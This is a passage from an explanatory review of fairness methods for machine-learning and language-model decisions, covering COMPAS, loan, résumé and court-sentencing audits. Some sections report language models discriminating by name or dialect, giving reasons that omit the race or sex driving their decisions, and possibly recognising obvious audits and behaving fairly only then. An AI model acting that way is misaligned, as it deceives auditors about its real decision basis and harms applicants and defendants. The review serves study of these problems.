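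The gaps may have narrowed for the same reason the AUC fell. Blending everyone into a few typical records removes detail, including detail that reveals a person's group and detail that helps predict the outcome. When Lahoti and colleagues trained a classifier to guess people's group, it did much worse on the new records than on the original ones with the protected attributes deleted. When they tuned the method for consistency alone, consistency rose to at least 97% and the demographic parity gap fell to 1 point or less, but the AUC was only 0.51 or 0.52. As before, the model's outputs were consistent and nearly equal across groups because it hardly distinguished between people.

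The method also works for ranking, where there is less room for such an effect because somebody has to come first. It made rankings more consistent but barely changed the protected group's share of the top ten places. On 57 searches for job candidates on the German site Xing, consistency rose from 93% to 100%, while the share fell from 32.5% to 31.1%. On 43 searches of Airbnb listings, consistency rose from 72% to 80% and the share from 47.4% to 49.1%. A method designed to equalise group shares raised the Xing share to as much as 48.6%, but consistency fell to 85%.

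### Asking people who is equally deserving

A year later, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, tried to bring human judgment into the metric. People find it hard to put a number on how alike two candidates are, but they can often say whether two candidates are equally deserving. The method links each pair of people who are, and then gives everyone a new record z that minimises

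(1 − γ) Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² Wᵢⱼ + γ Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² Fᵢⱼ.

Here W is large for two people with similar features, F is 1 for a linked pair and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how much the judgments count. Only the training data need judgments.

There is a good case that the method is fair when the judgments about who is similar are right. In an invented admissions example, two groups were equally able, but one had inflated test scores because its members could afford coaching and retakes. A simulated judge who knew about the inflated scores marked equally able applicants as similar. The resulting model had nearly equal admission rates and error rates across the groups, and it predicted ability better than a model trained on the original records. Accuracy and fairness did not conflict in this example because the original data were misleading.

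In their COMPAS experiment, Lahoti and colleagues thought it virtually impossible for a human judge to compare defendants of different races without bias. They therefore ranked African-American defendants and all others separately by an existing risk score, and linked people at the same position in the two rankings. They report nearly equal rates of positive predictions for the two groups. But a model that treats people at each rank in one group like people at the same rank in the other will have equal rates by construction, as with Xu and Strohmer's correction by percentile. Lahoti and colleagues state that their method assumes people at the same rank are alike, whatever their true risk.

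Lahoti and colleagues' experiment on American neighbourhoods is more interesting, because its metric did not use group labels. The task was to predict which communities were violent. They collected residents' safety ratings, from one to five stars, for about 1,500 communities, and linked communities that had the same rating. In the data, 86% of communities without a white majority were labelled violent, compared with 35% of those with one. Even so, they report nearly equal rates of positive predictions and errors for the two kinds of community.

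Those two results are hard to reconcile. By the formula above, a model with equal error rates that flagged 80% of violent communities and 20% of safe ones would have a gap in positive predictions of 0.51 × (0.80 − 0.20), or about 31 percentage points. The gaps in error rates and positive predictions can both be close to zero only if the model flags violent and safe communities at almost the same rate. But Lahoti and colleagues report that AUC fell by only a few points, so at least one of the gaps was probably larger than "nearly equal" suggests.

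The ratings may also have tilted the links in favour of African-American neighbourhoods because, as Lahoti and colleagues note, residents tend to see their own neighbourhood as safe. This would be a useful correction if the crime records exaggerate violence there, but would otherwise hide a real difference. A metric without group labels can therefore still include an assumption about how the groups compare.

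### Splitting one measure of unfairness in two

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrowed from economists' measures of income inequality to put individual and group unfairness on one scale. They give each person a benefit of

b = prediction − true outcome + 1.

For a loan, someone the bank refuses although they would have repaid gets 0, someone it approves although they will default gets 2, and everyone else gets 1. For n people with an average benefit of μ, total unfairness is

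(1/2n) Σ [(b/μ)² − 1],

which is 0 when everyone has the same benefit. To find the between-group part, replace each person's benefit with their group's average and apply the formula again. The within-group part is the remainder.

Suppose a bank has ten applicants in each of two groups. It judges everyone in group A correctly but refuses two people in group B who would have repaid. The average benefit is 1 in group A and 0.8 in group B. To equalize the averages, the bank approves two people in group B who will default, which raises that group's average to 1.

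| The bank's decisions | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses two good borrowers in group B | 0.0062 | 0.0494 | 0.0556 |
| Also approves two future defaulters in group B | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |

The gap between the groups has closed, but the total has nearly doubled, because the two good borrowers still have no loan and two other people have loans they can't repay.

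Speicher and colleagues prove a general version, which starts from the model with the lowest total unfairness at a required level of accuracy. If another model at that accuracy has a smaller between-group part, then minimising that part alone must raise the within-group part by enough to raise the total. This follows almost immediately from the definition of a minimum. Because the comparison is with the best available model, a bank whose current model is poor may still be able to reduce both parts at once.

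Another experiment, on COMPAS data, gradually tightened a limit on the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. Unfairness within the white group rose almost steadily as the limit tightened, and total unfairness rose over part of the range.

Their experiment tests how group fairness affects individual fairness, whereas the bank's question is about the reverse. But the same arithmetic applies in both directions. If the bank in the example starts with the second set of decisions and stops approving the future defaulters, its decisions become more accurate for individuals, total unfairness falls from 0.1000 to 0.0556, and a gap opens between the groups.

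The index is a limited measure of similar treatment because it compares people by what they deserve, not by how alike they are, and assumes the recorded outcomes are right. The between-group part can be small even when the gap between groups is large. In the first row of the table, the bank wrongly refuses a fifth of group B and nobody in group A, but the between-group part is only 11% of the total. On COMPAS, the total for a logistic regression reached about 0.6 while the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01. The between-group share grows as analysts divide people into more groups, and reaches 100% when every person is their own group.

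### Consistency that reaches one group more than another

Training for consistency can also benefit one group more than another. Song, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *GUIDE*, found this in graph neural networks, which learn about people partly from their connections, such as friendships on a social network. Methods for making these networks individually fair usually minimise the sum of

(difference between two people's outputs)² × (similarity of the two people)

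over all pairs. The sum doesn't record whose inconsistency it is. If the average inconsistency is 4 in both groups, training might lower it to 1 in one group and 3 in the other. The overall average would be half what it was, but the second group would now get treatment three times as inconsistent as the first.

Song and colleagues report this pattern for two methods, the 2019 method of Lahoti and colleagues and InFoRM, which is designed for graphs. Both gave the privileged group better individual fairness. Their own method, GUIDE, adds a third term to the training goal that penalises differences in average inconsistency between groups. On credit, income and social-network data, it had the best scores for both overall consistency and the difference between groups, with similar accuracy.

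This is an inequality in how reliably a model treats people. It differs from the earlier example of the college that chose carefully from only one group, where the inequality was in what people received. An auditor who reports a single consistency score for everyone would miss it. Later researchers have taken up the idea. *FairGC* (2026) applies it to clustering, where an algorithm sorts connected people into groups, and argues that most earlier work on graphs dealt with only one kind of fairness. *GraphGini* replaces a Lipschitz condition with the Gini coefficient, another measure of income inequality, and aims to improve both kinds.

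Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, that individual fairness can worsen group disparities because a uniform rule may restrict predictions for some subgroups more than others. Suppose a bank's metric lets two applicants' chances of a loan differ by at most 1 percentage point for each thousand of difference in their incomes. In a group with incomes from 20 to 100 thousand, chances can differ by up to 80 points. In a group with incomes from 30 to 34 thousand, they can differ by at most 4, even if half of those at the bottom of that range repay and nearly all of those at the top do. The bank applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule prevents it from giving the good borrowers in the second group a much better chance of a loan than the others in that group.

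## Consistency across repeated training runs

A bank can also test its procedure by comparing one person's results under many models, instead of two people's results under one. If it retrains its model on a slightly different sample of the same records, most applicants will get the same decision, but some won't. For those applicants, the decision depends on which old records were in the sample, which has nothing to do with them. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) describes this arbitrariness as a reason to doubt the procedural fairness of using such models for important decisions.

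### Scoring one person's decision

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define self-consistency as the chance that two retrained models agree about a person. To estimate it, they draw many samples from the training records, allowing the same record to appear more than once, and train a model on each. If B₁ of the B models make a positive decision about a person and B₀ make a negative one, then

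self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Suppose a bank trains ten models, and seven approve an applicant while three refuse her. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, 7 × 3 = 21 disagree, so her self-consistency, the share of pairs that agree, is 24/45, or 0.53. That is barely above the 0.5 expected from two coin tosses. If nine models approved her, it would be 0.8, and if all ten did, it would be 1.

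Cooper and colleagues trained 100 logistic regressions on COMPAS. The models all made the same prediction for one defendant but split evenly on another. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5.

Self-consistency does not measure whether decisions are right, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) also points out. A bank that refuses everyone is perfectly self-consistent. Self-consistency can also conflict with treating similar people consistently, which Dwork and colleagues achieved by letting a model randomize. Under such a model, an applicant with a 50% chance of a loan would get a different answer in half of all repeats.

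### Random error and shared error

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides a group's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that no model could avoid with the available features, bias is the error from a model too simple to fit the group's pattern, and variance is the error that changes with the training sample. Variance can be larger for a group with fewer records or more varied features. Ganesh and colleagues traced large swings in group fairness between versions of a model to unstable predictions for minority groups, according to *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023).

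Suppose two groups each include 100 loan applicants who would repay. Each time the bank retrains its model, the new model wrongly refuses 10 of them in group A, but a different 10 each time. In group B, every model refuses the same 20 because it marks down the district they live in. Each model also refuses 20 of the other 80, who also vary from model to model, because the bank has few records for group B. The bank then lets 101 models vote, and their random mistakes are independent.

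| Who decides | Good borrowers refused, group A | Good borrowers refused, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Majority vote of 101 models | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The vote removes nearly all the random mistakes, because an applicant whom only a quarter of the models refuse almost never loses the vote. It can't help the 20 people in the marked-down district, because all the models agree about them. Their self-consistency is 1, so an auditor who checked only self-consistency would count them among the most reliably judged applicants. The same would happen with the two bank branches, where biased records would lead every retrained model to the same mistake.

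*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) likewise notes that average self-consistency rises when many models misjudge the same people. Suppose ten models are each wrong about 20% of people. If the mistakes are spread evenly, two models misjudge each person, and everyone's self-consistency is 0.64. If all ten models misjudge the same 20% of people, everyone's self-consistency is 1, but the models are no more accurate.

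Poorly measured features can also cause shared errors. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that random errors in a feature flatten the line that a regression fits to it. If the line has 80% of its true slope, a group that averages 10 points above the population will get predictions about 2 points too low. Every retrained model will have roughly the same flattened line, so the bank can reduce this error by measuring the feature better but not by training more models.

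Voting can even widen the gap between two groups' approval rates. If 60% of the models approve each applicant in group A and 40% approve each applicant in group B, a single model approves about 60% of group A and 40% of group B. A majority vote of 101 independent models approves about 98% of group A and 2% of group B. The gap grows from 20 points to 96, much as it grew in the earlier example where the cutoff fell between two branches' scores.

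### Averaging models on real data

Cooper and colleagues went beyond voting with a method that abstains when a person's self-consistency is below a chosen level, which they set at 0.75. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree to reach that level. A person or some other process would have to handle the cases where the method abstains.

They trained several million models, without any fairness method, on COMPAS, Adult, two sets of credit records, newer Californian census data and mortgage applications from New York and Texas. The table shows results for random forests. Each gap is the difference between the two groups in percentage points, first for a typical single model and then for the combined models on the people those models didn't abstain on.

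| Data set | Share abstained on | Gap in total error | Gap in positive decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 54% of non-white, 54% of white defendants | 1.0 → 0.6 | 13.0 → 24.3 |
| Adult | 11% of women, 28% of men | 12.2 → 6.5 | 20.0 → 17.1 |
| Taiwan credit | 24% of women, 28% of men | 2.8 → 1.9 | 2.5 → 1.0 |
| California income | 32% of non-white, 35% of white people | 1.2 → 0.2 | 8.4 → 11.0 |
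| New York mortgages | 36% of non-white, 29% of white applicants | 3.3 → 1.3 | 7.9 → 6.5 |
| Texas mortgages | 32% of Hispanic, 26% of other applicants | 3.3 → 1.2 | 8.7 → 6.9 |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of the benchmarks are close to fair after accounting for arbitrariness, and that much of the unfairness found in earlier studies came from relying on a few unstable models. The main exception is Adult. A gap of about 5 points in total error between men and women also remained in predictions of employment in California.

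The gaps in total error shrank on all six data sets in the table, but unequal random error may not be the main reason. On the New York mortgages, the error rate fell from 20.7% to 7.3% for non-white applicants and from 17.4% to 6.0% for white applicants. The rate for non-white applicants was still about 1.2 times the rate for white applicants. The gap narrowed because there were fewer errors overall, not because non-white applicants had borne a larger share of the random ones.

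The Adult results also complicate the idea that groups with less data suffer more random error. Men make up about two-thirds of the records, but the models' predictions agreed less often for men than for women. This is probably because far fewer of the women had high incomes, so the models could more safely predict a low income for most of them.

The conclusion that the benchmarks are close to fair holds for total error but does not seem to hold for equalized odds. In Cooper and colleagues' tables, the false positive and false negative rates add up to the total error, so they appear to be shares of the whole group instead of shares of people with the same true outcome. On COMPAS, a typical random forest flagged 48.0% of non-white defendants, 18.0% of them wrongly, and missed another 19.0% who did reoffend. So in every 100 non-white defendants, it caught 30 of the 49 who reoffended, or 61%.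 The same calculation gives 49% for white defendants. When the differences among people who did not reoffend are included, the equalized odds gap was about 11 points for a typical single model and 18 points for the combined models.

### The cost of abstaining

Abstaining on more than half of COMPAS defendants leaves a court to decide most of the cases itself, and those are the hard ones. On Adult, the models would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the people they abstained on, compared with 17% of people overall. On German Credit, a combination of decision trees abstained on 65% of applicants and rated at least 97% of the others as good risks, so it did little to tell applicants apart.

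The burden can also fall unevenly across groups. Cooper and colleagues argue that sending more of one group's cases to another process is better than giving that group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions. That is reasonable if the other process is careful and quick. But if a New York lender refused everyone on whom its models disagreed, it would approve 55% of non-white applicants and 65% of white applicants, a gap of 10 points, compared with 7.9 for a typical single model.

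A second version of the method abstains less often, because each of its 101 models is already a majority vote of several others. It abstained on 11% of each group on COMPAS, and on 2% of women and 5% of men on Adult. The gaps between groups were less favourable, though. Total error differed by 10.7 points on Adult, and non-white defendants were flagged 18.6 points more often than white defendants on COMPAS.

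Cooper and colleagues make a stronger case that testing a few models is an unreliable way to measure fairness. Among 1,010 random forests trained on COMPAS, the error rate was 9 points higher for non-white defendants in one and 7 points higher for white defendants in another. An engineer could report bias in either direction by choosing between them. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) also describes a study in which one model's fairness scores varied widely with design and evaluation choices, so someone could manipulate the result. Small changes in a gap are therefore weak evidence when researchers have trained only a few networks, as in many of the experiments above.

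### When fairer outcomes make decisions more arbitrary

In *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, Long and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether making group outcomes fairer also makes individual decisions less arbitrary. They found that it can make them more arbitrary. They trained ten ordinary models on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. They then applied established fairness methods to each model.

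One task was predicting whether Brazilian students would score high or low in the humanities part of a college entrance exam. The fairness methods cut the equalized odds gap between racial groups from 28 points to 4, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But with two of the methods, scores across the ten retrained versions varied much more for half the students, and less for the other half, than scores from models trained without them. In another experiment on student performance, predictions for about 20% of students became comparable to a coin flip. The usual report of accuracy and group gaps would not reveal these effects on individual students.

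A fairness requirement can create disagreement between models, even if it leaves fewer acceptable models. Long and colleagues give an example with a single feature and a cutoff. Without the requirement, one cutoff is the most accurate, but its equalized odds gap is 15 points. If the gap is limited to 10 points, two cutoffs tie for the best accuracy. Anyone whose value lies between them gets a positive decision under one and a negative decision under the other, and the requirement gives no basis for choosing between the two.

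Equal error rates across groups also don't determine which people a model misjudges. Suppose two models each misjudge 10 of the 100 people in each of two groups, but never the same people. Each model is equally accurate for both groups, yet the models disagree about 20 people in each. Long and colleagues prove that with enough such models, every person can receive conflicting decisions.

Some methods add randomness on purpose. Suppose a bank approves 90% of group A's good borrowers and 75% of group B's. It can equalize these rates by randomly refusing one-sixth of the good borrowers it would have approved in group A. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* treats this kind of repair as raising one group's variance to improve fairness.

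Loosening the fairness limit did not reduce the arbitrariness. Long and colleagues compared models trained under strict and loose limits on a survey of American high-school students, and the scores varied about equally in both sets. But how arbitrary the decisions are depends on the method. One method they tested on the Brazilian data gave 90% of students the same decision in every version.

Long and colleagues reduce this variation by averaging the scores of several fair models. On the Brazilian data, averages of 30 models varied no more than ordinary models, and on the American data 17 were enough. The equalized odds gap stayed small in these tests, although they have no proof that it always will. Cooper and colleagues had suggested reducing variance before applying a fairness method, and warned that the method might bring the variance back. The results on the student data suggest that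 it often would, so a bank that reduces variance first should average again after the fairness step.

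## Language models: matched candidates and group outcomes

An employer that rents a large language model from another company usually can't retrain it with a fairness penalty, because the employer controls only the text it sends. Researchers therefore test these models from the outside, by adapting the résumé audits that social scientists use on human employers, which change only the name on an application. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes one audit of human employers, with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the rate at which employers contacted applicants by 2.1 percentage points.

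### What a matched-pair audit measures

To audit a language model, a researcher makes copies of a CV, loan file or court case that differ only in a name, a pronoun or a stated attribute such as race. She compares the model's answers to the copies and repeats this for many files. Suppose a model would invite 62 of 100 candidates to interview with men's names on their CVs, and 58 of the same 100 with women's names. The matched gap is 4 percentage points. Both sets of CVs have the same qualifications, so the composition component is zero by design and the treatment component is the whole gap.

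She can also count how many decisions change. If four change, all in men's favour, the model has a small and steady bias. If 30 change, 17 in men's favour and 13 in women's, the gap is still 4 points, but the name changes the decision for nearly a third of the candidates.

Neither number measures the gap among real applicants, whose qualifications differ. An auditor who changes only the name will miss other proxies. Suppose a model deducts 1 point for each missing year of experience, 2 points for a name typical of Black applicants and 1 point for living in a certain state. If Black applicants have three years' less experience on average, and all of them but no white applicants have such names and live in that state, they score 6 points lower on average. Swapping names reveals only 2 of those 6 points.

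To measure the rest of the gap, Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, generated 60,800 résumés for five occupations from American population surveys, so that education, experience, state and name vary with race and sex roughly as they do among real workers. They divide the effect of a protected attribute on the score into a direct part, a part that runs through qualifications and a part that runs through name and address. In the example, 3 points run through qualifications and 3 through name and address. American law makes a similar distinction, because an employer can defend a gap that arises from job-related criteria. They tested eight models and found five patterns of discrimination that can't be seen in the overall gap. They acknowledge that someone has to decide which features count as qualifications, and that other classifications are possible.

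### What recent audits found

Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, and models from the DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families) estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, estimates for the male versions were 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average. Differences between races were less consistent.

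The male and female versions had the same work history, education and skills, but some of their other wording differed. A male version might describe a "technical lead" and the female version a "people manager". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the expert. Where they could detect this effect, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Whether the rest is unequal treatment depends on whether leading technical work counts as a better qualification than managing people, so even an audit of matched candidates needs a similarity metric.

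Court cases allow a wider range of changes. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, started from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one fact at a time, across 65 attributes. These included the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial. They left out cases where the law makes the attribute relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. This produced 177,100 case descriptions, on which they tested 16 models. For each attribute they fitted

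ln(sentence in months + 1) = constant + effect of the changed fact + effect of the case.

The last term accounts for everything that stays the same between copies of a case, so the middle term measures only the effect of the changed fact. An effect of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer.

With 96 such effects per model and a 10% threshold for significance, about ten per model would look significant by chance. At the lowest randomness setting, 14 of 15 models had more significant effects than chance would explain. The models generally gave women shorter sentences where sex mattered, and tended to give rural defendants longer ones where household registration mattered. Studies of real courts have found both patterns.

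Hu and colleagues also found that the models whose sentences were closest to those of the real judges showed significant bias on more attributes. One would expect this if the models had learned the courts' habits, as in the earlier example of biased bank records. But the number of significant effects is a poor measure of the size of a bias, because a more consistent model will reach significance with a smaller bias. None of the models matched the real sentences closely, and the average difference was 65 months.

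Newer models do better on simple audits, but that may partly be because the audits are easy to recognise. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, on invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. In one task, the model divided $10,000 among several people. In the obvious version of the test, the requests differed only in the names. In the disguised version, they also described different circumstances, which were balanced across groups over the whole test.

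| What the names signalled | Version | Equal splits (median model) | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Obvious | 100% | $36 |
| Race | Disguised | 2% | $121 |
| Sex | Obvious | 100% | $25 |
| Sex | Disguised | 28% | $102 |

Nearly every model split the money equally when only the names differed, although Grok 4.20 did so in only about a third of the tests on race. The models may have detected an audit, or their training may have included similar pairs. Lukk also suggests, more charitably, that an equal split is right when the needs are equal, but that would not explain the gaps in the disguised version. Part of the increase in the disguised version may be noise. The averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so random variation in the amounts raises the averages, and the amounts barely vary when a model splits the money equally.

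The results also depended on the format of the question. When models rated one request at a time, they slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants over white ones. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants slightly behind white ones. This may partly explain why earlier audits of the same models disagreed.

All of these gaps are small compared with the effect of the reason someone needed help. On average, the models gave $691 more to people whose problem came from their own ordinary choices, such as quitting a job, than to people whose problem had a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. A model that applied this preference evenly would still give less to any group whose members more often have stigmatised histories, and a matched-pair audit that changes only the names would not detect this gap.

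### Removing race and gender inside the model

A model that shows little bias in a simple audit can show more when the prompt looks more like real work. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real information technology résumés with names that signalled race and sex, and told them not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the gaps between matched candidates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture. With Meta's details, the racial gap in interview rates rose to between 6 and 9 percentage points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 2 points to 11 for Mistral Small 24B. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text did not remove the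 bias.

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The edit has three steps:

1. Average the activations for texts that signal a white person and for texts that signal a Black person. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction for race. Do the same for gender.
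2. Find the midpoint between the two averages along each direction.
3. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation to that midpoint.

In symbols, an activation v becomes

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

for each direction, where u is the direction, scaled to length 1, v·u is how far v lies along it and b is the midpoint. If texts about white people average 6 along the direction for race and texts about Black people average 2, the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves to 4 and keeps its position in every other direction. The method resembles the projection that Yurochkin and colleagues tried on census records, but it works inside the model instead of on its inputs.

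The researchers took the directions from a set of invented scenarios and tested the edit on the real résumés. The edit typically reduced matched gaps to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5. It also worked when the résumés signalled race only through a college, such as Howard University, a historically Black institution, or Georgetown University. Deleting names would not have removed that signal. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. An employer can use the method only with access to the model's internals, which companies that rent out models seldom give.

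Karvonen and Marks measured gaps only between matched candidates, so their results don't show how the edit would affect the overall gap among the candidates an employer receives. If the white candidates had more experience on average, the edit could widen that gap, because it removes a bias that favoured Black candidates. In the earlier loan example, repairing a model that favoured group B opened a gap in the same way.

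### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text showed how the model decides, auditors could read it instead of using feature attribution. Karvonen and Marks checked this for Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For the 63 résumés where changing the race or sex changed the decision, none of the model's reasoning mentioned race or sex as a factor.

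The written reasons may still matter to the decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared reasoning about the same résumés when the candidate was a Black woman or a white man, and sorted the sentences into 16 types. One type described the candidate as overqualified and pushed the model towards a rejection. Across eight résumés, differences in which types of sentence appeared accounted on average for 77.5% of the effect of race and sex, though the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight. This suggests that the model often decides by the reasons it writes down, but that the candidate's race and sex influence which reasons it writes. Someone who read only one candidate's file would find a plausible argument, and the unequal treatment would show up only in a comparison of matched files, as it does with feature attributions.

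Reasoning can also make decisions depend more on a protected attribute. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, turned 5,000 records from each of three data sets into short descriptions and made a copy of each with the sex or race switched. They tested three models of similar size with and without written reasoning. The table shows the share of records on which the switch changed the decision, and the matched gap in percentage points. Each cell gives the figure without reasoning first, then the figure with it.

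| Model | Data set | Decisions changed | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Adult | 2.1% → 7.9% | 1.2 → 0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | COMPAS | 2.9% → 6.9% | 1.0 → 0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Credit | 0.5% → 2.1% | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| QwQ-32B | Adult | 3.2% → 9.0% | 2.1 → 0.4 |
| QwQ-32B | COMPAS | 0.3% → 7.0% | 0.3 → 3.7 |
| QwQ-32B | Credit | 2.5% → 12.0% | 2.1 → 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | Adult | 2.0% → 13.3% | 0.8 → 0.6 |
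| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | COMPAS | 0.3% → 12.5% | 0.3 → 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | Credit | 0.2% → 9.7% | 0.0 → 1.4 |

Reasoning increased the share of changed decisions in all nine cases, while the matched gap grew in four, shrank in four and stayed the same in one. The gap measures only the difference between changes in the two directions. With DeepSeek on Adult, reasoning added 646 changes. In 337 of them the model predicted a high income only for the man, and in 309 only for the woman, so they nearly cancelled. With QwQ on COMPAS, the model predicted reoffending only for the non-white copy in 269 cases and only for the white copy in 82, so the changes did not cancel.

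To see how this happens, Pan and colleagues cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and made the model answer immediately. For the newly changed decisions, the two copies usually started with nearly the same probability of a "yes" and moved apart as the reasoning went on, with the average difference rising from 0.02 without reasoning to 0.84 at the end. Reasoning made the models more confident in whichever answer they were moving towards.

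The large number of decision changes that cancel out is weak evidence of prejudice. The models always chose their most likely next word, which rules out random sampling as the cause, but any small change to a description might alter a long chain of reasoning. An audit that also changed an irrelevant detail would show how many decisions change for that reason alone. Either way, an applicant whose result depends on one word has reason to complain, much like one whose result depends on which old records were in the training sample.

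### Giving biased reasoning less weight

The closest test of whether a fairer procedure makes a language model's outcomes fairer is *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025). The researchers have a model reason about a case many times, score each chain of reasoning for bias and give the biased chains less weight in the final decision. The method never uses group outcomes, so any narrowing of group gaps would not be the result of training to equalise them.

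To train the scorer, they collected 255,000 steps of reasoning about questions that invite stereotypes, such as which of two people behaved badly when the text doesn't reveal it. GPT-4o-mini labelled 53,500 of the steps as biased, and a small model learned to predict those labels. For a new case, the scorer rates every step of 32 chains from 0 to 1, and a chain's score r is the average over its steps. The chain's vote then has the weight

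wₖ = exp(rₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ),

where τ controls how much fairness matters. In most of the experiments it was 0.2. Suppose two chains that cite a defendant's race score 0.70 each and conclude that he is at high risk of reoffending, while a third that ignores race scores 0.93 and concludes that he is at low risk. The third chain's vote counts exp(0.23/0.2), or about 3.2 times, as much as each of the others, so the decision is "low risk". A simple majority would have said "high risk". If τ were 0.8, the third chain would count only 1.3 times as much and would lose.

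Hall and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.2 with about 3 billion parameters on real data with known outcomes, so differences between the groups' circumstances could affect the results.

- On COMPAS, the gap in false positives between African American and white defendants fell by 25% to 75%, with no loss of accuracy.
- In decisions about whether to remove online comments, gaps between comments mentioning different religions or sexual orientations shrank by up to 40%, and accuracy rose by about 4 points.
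- In guessing people's occupations from their biographies, gaps between men and women narrowed by more than 20%.

These gaps are differences in error rates. A simple majority vote among the same 32 chains did not reliably reduce them and sometimes widened them. Instructions to reason fairly narrowed some gaps but reduced accuracy a lot.

This is good evidence that giving less weight to biased reasoning can narrow gaps between groups, but much of the gap remained. Hall and colleagues calculate the equalized odds gap by adding the two differences in error rates. For comments mentioning Christians and Muslims, it started above 60 points, so even a 40% cut would leave more than 36. Results were mixed when they used the scorer with a different model, Mistral 7B. On COMPAS, the equalized odds gap narrowed compared with a majority vote, but the gap in true positives widened.

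The gaps may also have narrowed because the scorer favors lenient conclusions. It was trained on questions where the fair answer was often that there was too little information to blame anyone, so it may give higher scores to reasoning chains that reach mild conclusions. If a model wrongly flags 40% of one group and 20% of another, and the scorer halves both rates, the gap falls from 20 points to 10 even though the reasoning is no more even-handed. Accuracy and gaps in error rates alone can't rule this out.

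The labels are also imperfect. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human judges on about 75% of a sample of steps, while the humans agreed with each other on 88%. GPT-4o-mini tended to mark any mention of a group as biased. In one COMPAS case, a chain that mentioned a stereotype and then relied on other evidence scored slightly lower than a chain that used the stereotype in its conclusion.

The scorer's biggest limit is that it can only find bias that the model writes down. The small Llama model openly cited a defendant's race as a reason to expect reoffending. Claude 4 Sonnet never mentioned race or sex in the 63 résumé decisions that depended on them, so a scorer that looks for stereotypes would probably have rated that reasoning as fair. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that their method is likely to miss bias visible only in statistical patterns. The method may therefore work worst on models that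 have learned not to mention race.

### Bias against a dialect

Models can also discriminate when the prompt doesn't mention race or include a name that suggests it. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues gave language models messages with the same meaning in standard American English and in African American English, and asked what the writers were like. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when the prompt named African Americans, but negative ones when only the dialect implied the writer's race. The contrast was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models trained with human feedback. The models also suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in the dialect.

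Training gives some reasons to expect this. *Dialect vs Demographics* notes that filters remove much African American English from training text, leaving it in 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major data sets. It also cites a finding that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often give higher scores to standard English.

A later test, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), used pairs of tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects. Models rated the writers one at a time or side by side, with or without a label naming the dialect. They showed more dialect bias when they rated the writers side by side. An audit that rates one text at a time may therefore underestimate the bias that appears when an employer asks a model to choose between candidates.

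An audit that swaps only names would miss all of this, because both copies of a cover letter would be in the same dialect. If an auditor treated writing style as a legitimate feature, the harm to African American applicants would appear as a difference in composition. Treating style this way might be defensible for a job that consists of writing formal English, but it is much harder to defend when the model infers from someone's dialect what kind of person they are.

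### When identical treatment is the wrong answer

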